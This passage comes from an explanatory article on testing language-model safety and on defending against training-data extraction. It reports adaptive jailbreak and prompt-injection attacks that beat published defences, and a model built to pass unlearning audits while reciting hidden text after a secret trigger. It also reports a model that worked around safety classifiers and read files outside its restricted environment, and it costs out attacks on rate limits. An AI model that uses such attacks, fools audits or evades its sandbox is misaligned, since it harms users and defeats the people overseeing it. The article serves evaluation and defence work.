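The results depend heavily on what counts as a failure. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, failed in 7.8 per cent of runs under the broadest definition, but most of those answers were gibberish, and only 1.3 per cent of all runs produced harmful answers. For Google's Gemma 3N, the figures were 19.5 and 5.4 per cent. Gemma failed 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS under the broadest definition and more than four times as often when only harmful answers counted.

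The October 2026 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, who repeated harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, is further evidence that a first refusal can mislead a tester. They obtained harmful answers at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software that ran the model. But they tested only 50 requests on one small model from 2023, and they don't claim that the differences in their study are statistically significant. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often this happens with the models of late 2026.

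### Attackers who respond to the defence

All of these limits apply only to prompts like those in the test, and an attacker has no reason to use such prompts. Even without an attacker, the results depend on which prompts the tester chooses. Ordinary requests to gpt-3.5-turbo produced almost none of the passages it was known to have memorised.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested how much an attacker gains by adapting to a defence. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, using either a fixed list of old attacks or a search program not adjusted to the defence. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

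Most of these attacks came from programs that try a prompt on the defended model, score the response and use the score to write better prompts. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so the high success rates are not due to an automatic judge counting failed attacks as successes.

Two of the defences rearrange or mark the text of the prompt to keep the model on the user's task. The success rate against them was as low as 1 per cent for a standard set of fixed attacks, but above 95 per cent for a search program that adapted to each defence. Against a third defence, which trains the model to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. The most resistant of the four separate detectors still let through 71 per cent of attacks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences reporting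 near-zero rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. One likely reason is that developers train or adjust a defence on the same kinds of attack they later use to test it.

One objection is that these attackers had advantages that real attackers might lack. The researchers assumed almost unlimited computing power, and when their program attacked the detectors, it received a confidence score after each attempt. They also state that they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort this would take. An attack that needs a lot of computing power may be no threat to a small company's chatbot.

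Still, the advantages do not explain all the results. One defence relies on a hidden test that the attacker is not supposed to know about. The search program succeeded against it 76 per cent of the time without being told how the defence worked, and 95 per cent with full knowledge. People in the competition, who had limited information, broke every defence they faced. On one subset of the tests, they collectively succeeded in all cases, while the search program succeeded in 69 per cent. A company therefore can't rely on an automated search to find every weakness, although a comparison of hundreds of people with one program doesn't show that a typical person is the better attacker.

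Even an adaptive test can become out of date. The security company Gray Swan builds an attacking program called Shade, which learns from earlier attempts. Gray Swan trained an older version against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on newer ones. It trained a newer, stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded when the models' reasoning was switched on, as reported in Anthropic's September card.

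| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68 | 90.93 | 18.21 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70 | 86.87 | 34.09 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26 | 56.87 | 12.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30 | 19.47 | 15.76 |

Opus 5 looked more than three times as safe as Fable 5.1 against the older attacker, but it was the weakest of the four models against the stronger one. Anthropic warns that both attackers had practised on the 40 scenarios used in the test, which an outsider usually couldn't do, so the 90.93 per cent figure does not predict how often real attacks will succeed. But anyone who had taken 2.68 per cent as a skilled attacker's maximum success rate would have been badly wrong.

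Scores also depend on where the attacks in a fixed list came from. Another Gray Swan benchmark uses 1,804 attacks that people wrote in public competitions. Models that were targets in those competitions tend to do worse on it, because people tailored the attacks to them. Anthropic now leaves such models out of its comparison. This is fairer, but the remaining models then face attacks written for other models. A new round of competition attacks could change their scores, and may already have changed Opus 5's. The attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent on an earlier version of the benchmark, according to The Decoder, and 4.8 per cent after Gray Swan added 670 attacks and nine scenarios. The later test also sent some requests to an older model, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

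### Changes after the test

A test result describes the system on the day of the test, so the tests have to be run again when the model changes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after the September card, and replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic ran its prompt-injection tests again for Opus 5.5, and the summary of that model's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every one.

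A company can change a model's test results without changing the model. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possibly related to cyberattacks, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. In the test with the older version of Shade, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 produced 95 per cent of the valid responses credited to Fable 5.1, so the test mostly measured Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded in 9.77 per cent of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

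Zero failures in 369 answers does not prove that Fable 5.1 is immune, because by the rule of three its failure rate could still be as high as 0.8 per cent. The classifier also determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered, and may have removed the most dangerous ones. The figures do show that adjusting the classifier could change the product's score even if both models stayed the same.

Testers can also lose track of the settings. Gray Swan discovered that runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had used reasoning, because a default in Anthropic's interface had changed. Specialists working with the developer missed the change at first, and a small company that builds on someone else's model is even less likely to notice one.

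Companies should run the suite again after every update, and the UK government's guidance recommends continuous testing. This solves the problem for changes that the company knows about, but it doesn't help if a supplier alters a filter without notice or an attacker puts new instructions on a web page that the assistant reads.

### Judges that change their minds

Large tests produce too many answers for people to read, so testers usually have another language model judge whether each answer is a failure. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of the chip company Qualcomm, measured how much the randomness of such judges affects attack success rates. They tried four kinds of jailbreak on five open models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, and used two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, as judges.

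Testers commonly count an attack as successful after one harmful verdict. When the researchers required ten harmful verdicts out of ten, the success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. For one attack, it fell from 96 to 80 per cent. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to zero, so the researchers attribute it entirely to the judge's randomness. Changing the temperature of the model under attack had no consistent effect.

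A single run can overstate a risk as well as understate it. If a borderline answer is as likely to be judged harmful as not, a test that relies on one verdict will count it as a successful attack half the time. An attack can also succeed by chance because the target model's answers vary. Monteuuis and colleagues describe jailbreak prompts that had worked once but then succeeded in only five of ten attempts.

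The target model's randomness matters as well as the judge's. Larsen's study of refusals, which sampled new answers, found that the target's behaviour changes between runs. In the earlier test, the judge seems to have scored the same saved answer ten times, because new answers would be very unlikely to produce exactly the same rate every time. If so, the test could not detect variation in the target, and its design explains the flat result at temperature zero.

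Requiring ten harmful verdicts also undercounts successful attacks. A judge that recognises a truly harmful answer 95 per cent of the time will do so ten times in a row only 60 per cent of the time, so the rule would reject four in ten real successes. This probably explains part of the drop the study found when it raised the judge's temperature from 0 to 1. Under the ten-verdict rule, the success rate of one unchanged attack fell from 86 to 32 per cent. Taking the majority of several verdicts would reduce the noise without rejecting so many real successes.

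A judge at temperature zero can give the same wrong verdict every time. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a less widely spoken language. The judge that looked only for words of refusal counted 96.0 per cent as successful, and the stricter one counted 2.7 per cent. The attacks ranked first of eight with one judge and last with the other. The researchers examined 50 final answers from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Monteuuis and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Schwinn and others, in which language models that judged adversarial tests did only slightly better than chance on average.

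This premise is strongest for vague criteria such as harmfulness. It hardly applies to exact-match tests for extraction, or to anything else an ordinary program can check, such as whether a file still exists.

### Would a deterministic model solve the problem?

Suppose a company removed all randomness from a model, so that each prompt always got the same answer, and used a perfectly reliable program to judge the answers. One run would then settle whether the model responds safely to a given prompt, but the company could test only a minute fraction of the possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible prompts of just twenty tokens. The model could therefore pass every test and still fail on the next prompt that anyone tried.

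Tests can't establish that a large language model is safe, mainly because nobody can guarantee how it will respond to every prompt. Random sampling of tokens makes this problem worse but does not create it. Ordinary software is mostly deterministic, and passing its tests still doesn't prove that it has no bugs. But programmers can sometimes get a stronger guarantee for ordinary software by reasoning about its code. A parameterised query, for example, stops SQL injection whatever a visitor types, including text that nobody has tested.

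Experiments indicate that lowering the temperature is not a dependable safety measure. The search programs in *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded by finding better prompts, and would not have needed random answers. Broadwater found that the failure rate of three of the four models hardly changed between temperatures of 0 and 0.8. For GPT-OSS 20B, it fell from about 8 to 3 per cent as the temperature rose. Most of that model's failures at temperature zero were gibberish, so always choosing the most likely token may have produced nonsense that sampling would have avoided.

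Randomness still makes some parts of testing harder. A model that passes a prompt once may fail it on a later run, so an attacker can succeed by sending the same words again. Repairs are also harder to confirm. If a prompt used to fail once in 100 runs, 50 clean runs after a change are weak evidence of a fix, because the old model would have passed all 50 about 60 per cent of the time.

Randomness can also hinder attackers. A program searching for a working prompt may keep one that succeeded by luck and waste effort building on it. Monteuuis and colleagues found that attack programs can correct for this by keeping only prompts that succeed ten times in a row. Doing so raised the success rate in the later ten-verdict test by 12 to 30 percentage points. But each extra check takes more queries, which cost money and may attract attention.

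Randomness also makes each attack less certain. If an attacker sends the same malicious email to 1,000 people whose assistants are deterministic and identically configured, it may work on all of them or on none. If the assistants sample their answers and the email has a 1 per cent chance of working on each, it will work on about ten. That is far fewer than 1,000, but enough for an attacker who needs only ten victims and doesn't care who they are.

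The benefit to the defender is greatest if failed attempts raise an alarm. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and each failure has a 5 per cent chance of getting the attacker's account closed. The chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.17$$

An attacker who could make unlimited attempts without raising an alarm would almost certainly succeed. Cutting the attacker off early depends on the company noticing the failed attempts, and this protection is weaker against someone who can open many accounts.

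### What fixed suites do well

A fixed suite can prove that a model has a fault, even though it can't prove that the model is safe. Since the prompts stay the same, it is also the natural way to check for a regression, meaning an update that has made the model worse. Anthropic made this kind of comparison when it tested how Opus 5.5, used as an agent, responded to malicious requests. The new model refused a smaller share of them than any other model tested, although it was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work. A company that tested only with new, adaptive attacks would find it harder to tell whether the model or the attacker had changed.

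Test suites are cheap and easy to repeat, and they stop a company from reintroducing a fault that it has already fixed. A fixed list of known attacks is also a fair test of protection against people who copy prompts from the internet, and these people probably make up a large share of would-be attackers.

Randomness also limits the use of a fixed suite to compare a model before and after an update. If the model's failure rate rises from 1 to 2 per cent, a tester needs about 2,300 runs of each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level. With 300 runs of each, the expected result is three failures before the update and six after it, and chance alone often produces a difference that small.

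### What better testing reports

A useful report gives the number of runs and a range for the failure rate, as well as a single percentage. Monteuuis and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which works well even if the observed rate is close to zero:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed failure rate, $n$ is the number of runs, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. Three failures in 300 runs give a range of 0.3 to 2.9 per cent. Without such a range, readers may mistake chance differences for real ones. When Shade attacked models controlling a computer screen, it succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and five times against Opus 5. Anthropic rightly describes that difference as indistinguishable from noise.

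Those 2,800 attempts covered only 14 scenarios, and 200 attempts in one scenario provide little information about others. Anthropic therefore also reports how many scenarios had at least one success. In the coding test with the stronger attacker and extra safeguards, 12.80 per cent of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The first figure describes the success rate of a single attempt, and the second describes the success of an attacker who can keep trying.

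Reporting success by number of attempts makes this explicit. The September card gives these percentages for Gray Swan's benchmark of competition attacks:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

The strongest model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2 per cent after 15 attempts. For an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, the rate in an earlier Gray Swan test rose from 4.7 per cent with one attempt to 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The single-attempt rate alone would not have shown how quickly the risk grew. The tests differ, so comparing their figures gives only a rough measure of progress, but newer models seem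 much harder to attack with prompts of this kind.

A good report also separates results by how people use the model, because a result for coding may not apply to a browser. VentureBeat wrote that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 was unusual in doing this for prompt injection. A report should also state which safeguards were on, which model actually answered, and whether the attacker could adapt. For example, in Anthropic's browser test of Fable 5.1, no attack succeeded in 110 scenarios with the strongest safeguards on. But the attacks had been written against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt to those safeguards, so this result is much weaker evidence than the same result against a new version of Shade would be.

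Some failures will appear only after release. A June 2026 card from Anthropic includes results from a live bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. Anthropic also monitors its own staff's use of its models, and through this monitoring found rare cases of Fable 5.1 working around safety classifiers. External evaluators, not the company's internal tests, discovered that the same model had read files outside its restricted environment. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody thought to test for, but only after they have happened. For example, if a chatbot gives a stranger somebody's telephone number, the company can prevent the next leak but can't take back the number.

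## Defences that change what the model learns

A model cannot recite text it never memorised, however many prompts an attacker sends. Developers can therefore try to prevent extraction by changing the training data or how the model learns from it. This helps only with text that is hard to predict, such as a telephone number. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, found that an attacker could easily get GPT-2 or Llama 3.1 8B to produce some passages that were not in the training data, presumably because their wording was predictable.

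### Removing personal data and secrets

Before training, developers can use programs to delete material the model should not learn. Search patterns find text formatted like a telephone or card number, and classifiers look for less regular material, such as medical details. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) write in *VaultGemma*, a report on a small open model from Google, that the company filtered out "certain personal information or other sensitive data". They acknowledge that huge datasets can still contain sensitive information after such filtering.

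A filter that finds 99.9 per cent of a hundred million telephone numbers leaves 100,000 in the data. Deleting names doesn't always make a text anonymous, since a job, a village and an illness may together identify one person. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies to support the view that simple anonymisation offers too little protection. A stricter filter also removes useful information, such as a hospital's telephone number along with a patient's.

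Removing only some copies of a secret still helps if the secret appears many times. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and telephone numbers in fine-tuning data, then prompted each model with the text that came before a secret. In one experiment they varied the number of copies of the same 50 secrets. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, reproduced none of the secrets when each appeared once, 36 per cent at five copies, 90 per cent at ten and 98 per cent at 50. A filter that missed five of the 50 copies of each secret would therefore have prevented more than half of the leaks that occurred at 50 copies.

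### Removing repeated text

Deduplication means finding repeated text in the training data and keeping one copy. The experiment with planted secrets shows why this should help, but not how many copies are safe. In the main part of the study, with ten copies, Llama 3.2 1B revealed 64 per cent of the secrets, while Gemma 3 1B revealed almost none.

The Pythia models allow a direct test because their developers trained versions with and without deduplication. Nasr and colleagues included four of them in their test of open models. The table gives the number of different 50-token sequences they extracted from each and their estimate of the minimum that further prompting would reveal.

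| Model | Sequences found | Estimated minimum total |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 811,384 | 4,366,732 |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated | 837,582 | 4,147,688 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,281,172 | 6,762,021 |
| Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated | 1,313,758 | 6,761,831 |

Deduplication lowered the estimated minimum number of sequences by 5 per cent for the smaller Pythia model and by only 190 sequences for the larger one. The number of sequences found rose slightly for both. The estimates can also be far too low. When the researchers generated 500 times as much text from another model, GPT-Neo 6B, they found more than eight times its estimated minimum. The small differences for Pythia are therefore little evidence of any benefit.

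Pythia's developers removed only near-copies of whole documents, so a software licence quoted on many otherwise different pages could remain. They also trained both versions on the same number of tokens, which meant they went through the smaller, deduplicated collection about one and a half times. The result shows that this procedure achieved little, but it is weak evidence about whether removing repeated passages more thoroughly would help.

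Even thorough deduplication won't find a telephone number that appears on 50 differently worded pages, and models can memorise some passages from a single copy. Deduplication can also conflict with developers' other aims, because they often repeat good sources on purpose. Google's training mixture for VaultGemma, for example, could include the same document up to seven times.

Liu and colleagues suggest that crude deduplication could make extraction easier. They found that unusual passages were among the easiest to extract, and reason that removing near-copies makes the remaining text more distinctive. They did not test this, and the results with planted secrets give a strong reason to expect the opposite.

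### Training a model to refuse

Developers can also leave the training data unchanged and train the finished model not to reproduce it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. But the memorised text can stay in the weights, and attacks such as word repetition and fine-tuning can still extract it.

A model trained to refuse a request can still comply if someone repeats it enough times. Stronger refusal training makes this rarer, but may make the model refuse harmless requests, such as one for a poem that is out of copyright.

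A related method, ParaPO, trains a model to prefer a paraphrase of a memorised passage over the exact wording. Liu and colleagues list it among the defences that add a training stage. It suits novels and news articles better than personal data, because a telephone number has no useful paraphrase.

### Unlearning

Developers use unlearning to try to remove the influence of particular text from a trained model, for example after someone asks a company to erase their data. The surest way is to retrain the model from scratch without the text, but this is very expensive for a large model. Most practical methods approximate this by training the existing model a little further, so that the unwanted text becomes less probable and the rest of the model's behaviour changes as little as possible.

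Evidence suggests that approximate unlearning can hide text without removing it. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) cites studies in which light fine-tuning on loosely related public data led models to reproduce the exact text they had supposedly forgotten. If the new data did not contain the passage, the weights must still have encoded it. These studies show that a model's failure to reproduce text straight after unlearning is poor evidence that the text has been removed, though they do not prove that every method fails.

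Checking whether a model has forgotten a document is difficult even with access to the model's probabilities. Auditors often measure how well the model predicts the document, and treat poor prediction as a sign that the text is gone. Che and colleagues built a model that predicts every part of a document exactly as if it had never learned it, but recites the document after a secret trigger. When they tried this on a language model with at least a billion weights, the model passed the standard audits, but one prompt recovered the text.

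Such a model is unlikely to arise by accident, because somebody has to control its training, but the possibility matters if a company has a motive to pass an audit without deleting anything. Noor and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in honestly trained models. One of their tests was very good at recognising which secrets had been in the training data. But given one secret that leaked and one that did not, it ranked the leaked one higher only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

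### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one item in the training data can affect the model. Suppose a company trains a model twice, once with a certain web page in the data and once without it. Training involves random choices, so each run could produce many different models. Differential privacy requires every possible model to be almost as likely with the page as without it.

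Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyGuard*, state the standard definition. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one item and every set of outcomes $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The set $S$ might contain all the models that would print Alice's telephone number. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are zero, her page makes no difference to the chance of getting such a model. If $\varepsilon$ is 2, the page can multiply that chance by at most $e^2$, or about 7.4. The number $\delta$ allows for some additional probability, which developers try to make tiny.

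To meet the definition, developers change how the model learns from each batch of training sequences. In ordinary training, the software calculates a gradient for each sequence, which is a list of the changes to the weights that would make that sequence more probable, and averages these lists. Private training uses

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \text{random noise}\right)$$

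where $B$ is the number of sequences in the batch, $g_i$ is the gradient of sequence $i$ and $\lVert g_i \rVert$ is its length. The first change, called clipping, shrinks any gradient longer than $C$ to length $C$. If $C$ is 1, a page with an astonishing number on it might have a gradient of length 20, and clipping divides it by 20. The second change adds random noise to every entry in the total.

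The noise does little harm to patterns that many sequences share. If half a million gradients push a weight in the same direction, their total is far larger than the noise. A fact from one page contributes a single clipped gradient, which the noise can largely hide. Choosing each batch at random adds protection, because an outsider cannot tell which updates used the page.

Clipping alone is not a dependable defence. Noor and colleagues found that it delayed leaks from Llama 3.2 1B, which revealed almost nothing after ten copies but every secret after 50. With Gemma 3 1B, clipping raised the share of secrets revealed after 50 copies from 62 to 83 per cent.

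When the researchers added noise at $\varepsilon = 5$, none of the four models revealed a secret in 9,600 tests. Sampling ten answers per secret also produced no leaks. However, only 960 of the main tests involved secrets with 50 copies. The researchers also warn that stronger attacks or more attempts might succeed.

### VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights, with differential privacy from the start. It used the same 13-trillion-token dataset as for Gemma 2. Sinha and colleagues give the model's guarantee as $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 and $\delta$ of at most $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$, or about one in nine billion. VaultGemma was the largest open model trained this way when Google released it in September 2025, and studies from September and November 2026 still use it as their example.

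The protected item is one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a document or a person. Google's software packed short documents together and split long ones, so a novel is spread over many sequences, each with its own guarantee. Two sequences that contain the same text count as separate items.

Google ran the usual test for discoverable extraction on about a million passages from the training data. It detected no memorised passages, even when it counted outputs within an edit distance of 10 per cent as matches. Every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had a detectable rate of memorisation. By the rule of three, finding none in a million tests puts the average rate below about three in a million, but because the passages were drawn broadly from the data, the result is weak evidence about those that appear most often.

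Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, on 14,460 passages that they say each appear at least five times in the Pile. It completed 7.6 per cent exactly, and 9.8 per cent with five tries at each. Llama 3.2 1B, a model of similar size without differential privacy, completed 10.7 per cent with one try. In one case VaultGemma supplied the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of digits and letters that nobody could guess.

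This is consistent with Google's guarantee, which weakens with every extra copy of a passage. If the guarantee is correct, the hash almost certainly appeared in many training sequences. The researchers had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not check this or count the copies of any other passage.

Their second experiment is less convincing. They asked for the contact details of people with common first names, and two of the 200 answers matched a real person. But six templates and ten names make only 60 different prompts, so many of the queries were repeats, and with greedy decoding a repeated prompt should get the same answer. They state that the matches do not prove memorisation.

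### The cost in knowledge

Private training makes the model less capable. VaultGemma scored 11.2 per cent on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Gemma 3 1B, its non-private counterpart, scored 39.8 per cent. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the scores were 39.1 and 61.0 per cent. Sinha and colleagues judged VaultGemma to be about as capable as non-private models from about five years earlier. Each training update used about 518,000 sequences, because large batches reduce the effect of the noise. Google Research's announcement, *VaultGemma*, adds that the noise makes training less stable and much more expensive.

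The protection itself causes part of the loss of knowledge. It weakens the learning of any fact that appears on only one page, whether the fact is private or useful. Ramesh and colleagues taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, over 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With $\varepsilon$ at 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at 13 or below the model learned none of the facts. These thresholds do not carry over to other models, because the experiment used only five facts at each frequency and VaultGemma, trained with very large batches, learned many facts under a stricter limit.

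A model that has not learned a fact may still answer a question about it. Ramesh and colleagues had models write encyclopaedia articles and used an automatic checker to count the correct claims. On scientific topics, 39.5 per cent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4 per cent for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1 per cent, even though it was released in 2019 and the original articles all dated from after 2020. A wrong telephone number is better for privacy than the right one, but it may belong to somebody else.

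A company can instead use differential privacy only when fine-tuning an ordinary model. This protects the company's own records but not anything the model memorised in pre-training. It can also reduce accuracy. In the experiments by Noor and colleagues, accuracy on a test of logical inference with three possible answers fell from 79 to 47 per cent for Llama 3.2 1B, and from 87 to 74 per cent for Gemma 2 2B. VaultGemma fell from 54 to 32 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. When the researchers fine-tuned VaultGemma without privacy, it revealed 46 per cent of the secrets that appeared 50 times, so private pre-training does not protect data added later.

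### Which protections hold for any prompt

An attacker can choose any prompt and send it many times, so the most useful protection is one that does not depend on either.

| Method | Does it limit extraction for any prompt and any number of attempts? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Yes, for text it removes completely | Copies the filter misses |
| Deduplication | No | Text memorised from the remaining copies |
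| Refusal training | No | Unusual prompts, repetition and fine-tuning |
| Approximate unlearning | No | Text that returns after fine-tuning |
| Retraining without the text | Yes, if no copies remain | Cost, and finding every copy |
| Differential privacy | Yes, up to a stated probability | Repeated or easily guessed text |

Filtering and retraining protect only what the developer manages to find. Differential privacy covers every sequence, including those that nobody recognised as sensitive. Its limit follows from the definition. Let $S$ be the set of models from which an attacker's method would recover a secret, and let $\kappa$ be the chance of success if the secret's sequence had not been in the data. The attacker can then only guess, and the definition gives

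$$P(\text{extraction}) \le e^{\varepsilon}\kappa + \delta$$

Che and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of prompts, even if each depends on the answers to earlier ones. The limit depends on the number of final guesses. For one guess at a random ten-digit telephone number, $\kappa$ is one in ten billion, and VaultGemma's guarantee limits the chance of success to less than one in a billion. If the attacker can check 1,000 candidates, the limit rises to about 0.7 in a million, only about seven times the chance of finding the number in 1,000 guesses without the model.

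This protection weakens quickly if the number appears in several sequences, because the inequality has to be applied once for each one, and the limit grows by a factor of about 7.4 each time. The table shows the result for one final guess with VaultGemma's values.

| Sequences containing the number | Highest chance of extraction the guarantee allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | about one in 1.2 billion |
| 5 | about one in 390,000 |
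| 7 | about one in 7,100 |
| 10 | 5.7 per cent |
| 12 | no limit |

These are worst-case limits, so a model may leak less than they allow. For 50 copies and an $\varepsilon$ of 5, the same calculation gives no limit, yet Noor and colleagues observed no leaks. Melis and colleagues at Meta argue that such worst-case limits are often too cautious and make models much less useful. They favour measuring leaks by attacking the model, but this gives evidence only about the attacks tried.

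The guarantee is also weak for secrets that are easy to guess. If a secret has four equally likely values, an attacker has a 25 per cent chance of guessing it without the model, and an $\varepsilon$ of 2 allows that chance to rise to as much as 90 per cent with it. Differential privacy also does not guarantee that a model will never print a given text. Liu and colleagues point out that it limits how much one item adds to the chance of producing a passage, and that this chance may already be high for a famous book. It therefore gives little protection to a novel quoted on thousands of web pages, but a great deal to a telephone number that appears on one page.

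## Defences around the deployed model

If a model has memorised a novel despite its developer's precautions in training, the company that runs it can still check each answer before the user receives it, or limit how many requests one person can make. It can defend against prompt injection by screening the text that reaches the model and restricting what the model can do. Most of these defences only make successful attacks rarer, but a few each make one particular harm impossible, no matter what the attacker sends or how often.

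### Comparing answers with known text

An output filter against recitation searches the model's answers for stretches of known text. It usually compares n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens. If n is 10, a 500-token answer contains 491 overlapping n-grams, and the filter has to look up each one.

Searching the whole training set every time would be far too slow. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, used a Bloom filter, which records which runs are in a collection without storing their text. It is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a run, the software calculates several positions from its text and sets the bits there to 1. To look up a run, it calculates the positions in the same way. If any of those bits is 0, the run is not in the collection. If all are 1, it probably is, although other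 runs may have set the same bits. With $m$ bits, $N$ stored runs and $k$ positions per run, the chance of a false alarm is about

$$\left(1 - e^{-kN/m}\right)^k$$

With ten bits for each stored run and seven positions checked per run, the filter wrongly reports 0.8 per cent of unstored runs as stored. It never misses a run that it has stored. Ippolito and colleagues needed 1.6 gigabytes for the 800-gigabyte Pile because they stored only runs that occur more than once. Storing every run would have taken 40.5 gigabytes.

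A simple filter waits for the complete answer, rejects it if it contains a match, and has the model try again. If the model gives a memorised passage such a high probability that every attempt repeats it, the user gets no answer. Ippolito and colleagues instead check each token before the software adds it to the answer. If the token would complete a stored run, the software sets its probability to zero and picks another. A false alarm changes one word instead of blocking the whole answer.

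Blocking stored runs of training text makes it impossible for the model to output them, for any prompt and any number of attempts. But the guarantee covers only exact copies. When researchers applied the method to GPT-Neo, some answers were still close to the original, because the model could change one token in every ten and otherwise continue the memorised text.

The researchers found the same weakness in GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant with an optional filter that blocked suggestions if about 150 characters matched public code. The filter stopped Copilot from completing a famous function from a video game. When the researchers presented the code in a different style, Copilot completed the function in that style, so its output no longer matched the public code. Even without this change, some of Copilot's suggestions passed the filter because they contained small errors in spelling,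 capital letters or spacing.

Copilot has changed since 2022, but any filter that requires an exact match has this gap. The gap is particularly serious for personal data. A ten-token filter can block the sentence in which a telephone number appeared, but if the model puts the number in a new sentence, the filter may find no matching run. Blocking every telephone number would prevent this, but it would also block the useful ones.

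A filter that matches text more loosely catches more copies but also blocks more legitimate text. In *Encountering the finishReason*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer complains that Gemini's recitation filter blocked the transcription of documents that the developer had permission to use. Stating this permission in the prompt made no difference, which is inconvenient but reasonable, since anyone could make the same claim. In its message to developers about such blocks, Google says only that the output may resemble existing copyrighted works.

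The book experiments are better evidence of how well these filters work than the companies' descriptions. Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their method on 9 September 2025, and it still worked on some of the systems 90 days later.

### Rate limits and the attacker's budget

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make in a given time. Hayes and colleagues suggest that this can prevent an attacker from making enough attempts to extract training data.

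Suppose a company allows each account 100 requests a day, and each attempt uses 100 tokens of input and 100 of output. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, so an attempt costs about half a cent. The table shows what an attacker would need for a 90 per cent chance of extracting a passage.

| Chance per attempt | Attempts | Time with one account | Time with 50 accounts | Cost |
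|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 3 days | 1 day | $1 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 24 days | 1 day | $11 |
| One in a million | 2.3 million | 63 years | 15 months | $11,000 |

If the model also wrote 1,000 reasoning tokens on each attempt, the cost would be about nine times as high. Even that cost would deter few attackers from targeting the first two passages.

The daily limit delays the attack but doesn't prevent it, because the allowance resets each morning. To keep the attacker's chance of ever extracting the second passage below 5 per cent, the company could allow no more than 51 attempts in total. It would also have to recognise when several accounts belong to one person, or to people working together.

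Attackers can also share successful prompts. Finding one that got GPT-4.1 to continue *Harry Potter* took 5,179 attempts, but someone who copies a working prompt from a website can skip that search. A rate limit also can't prevent the extraction of a passage that the model produces on the first request.

### Classifiers that screen incoming text

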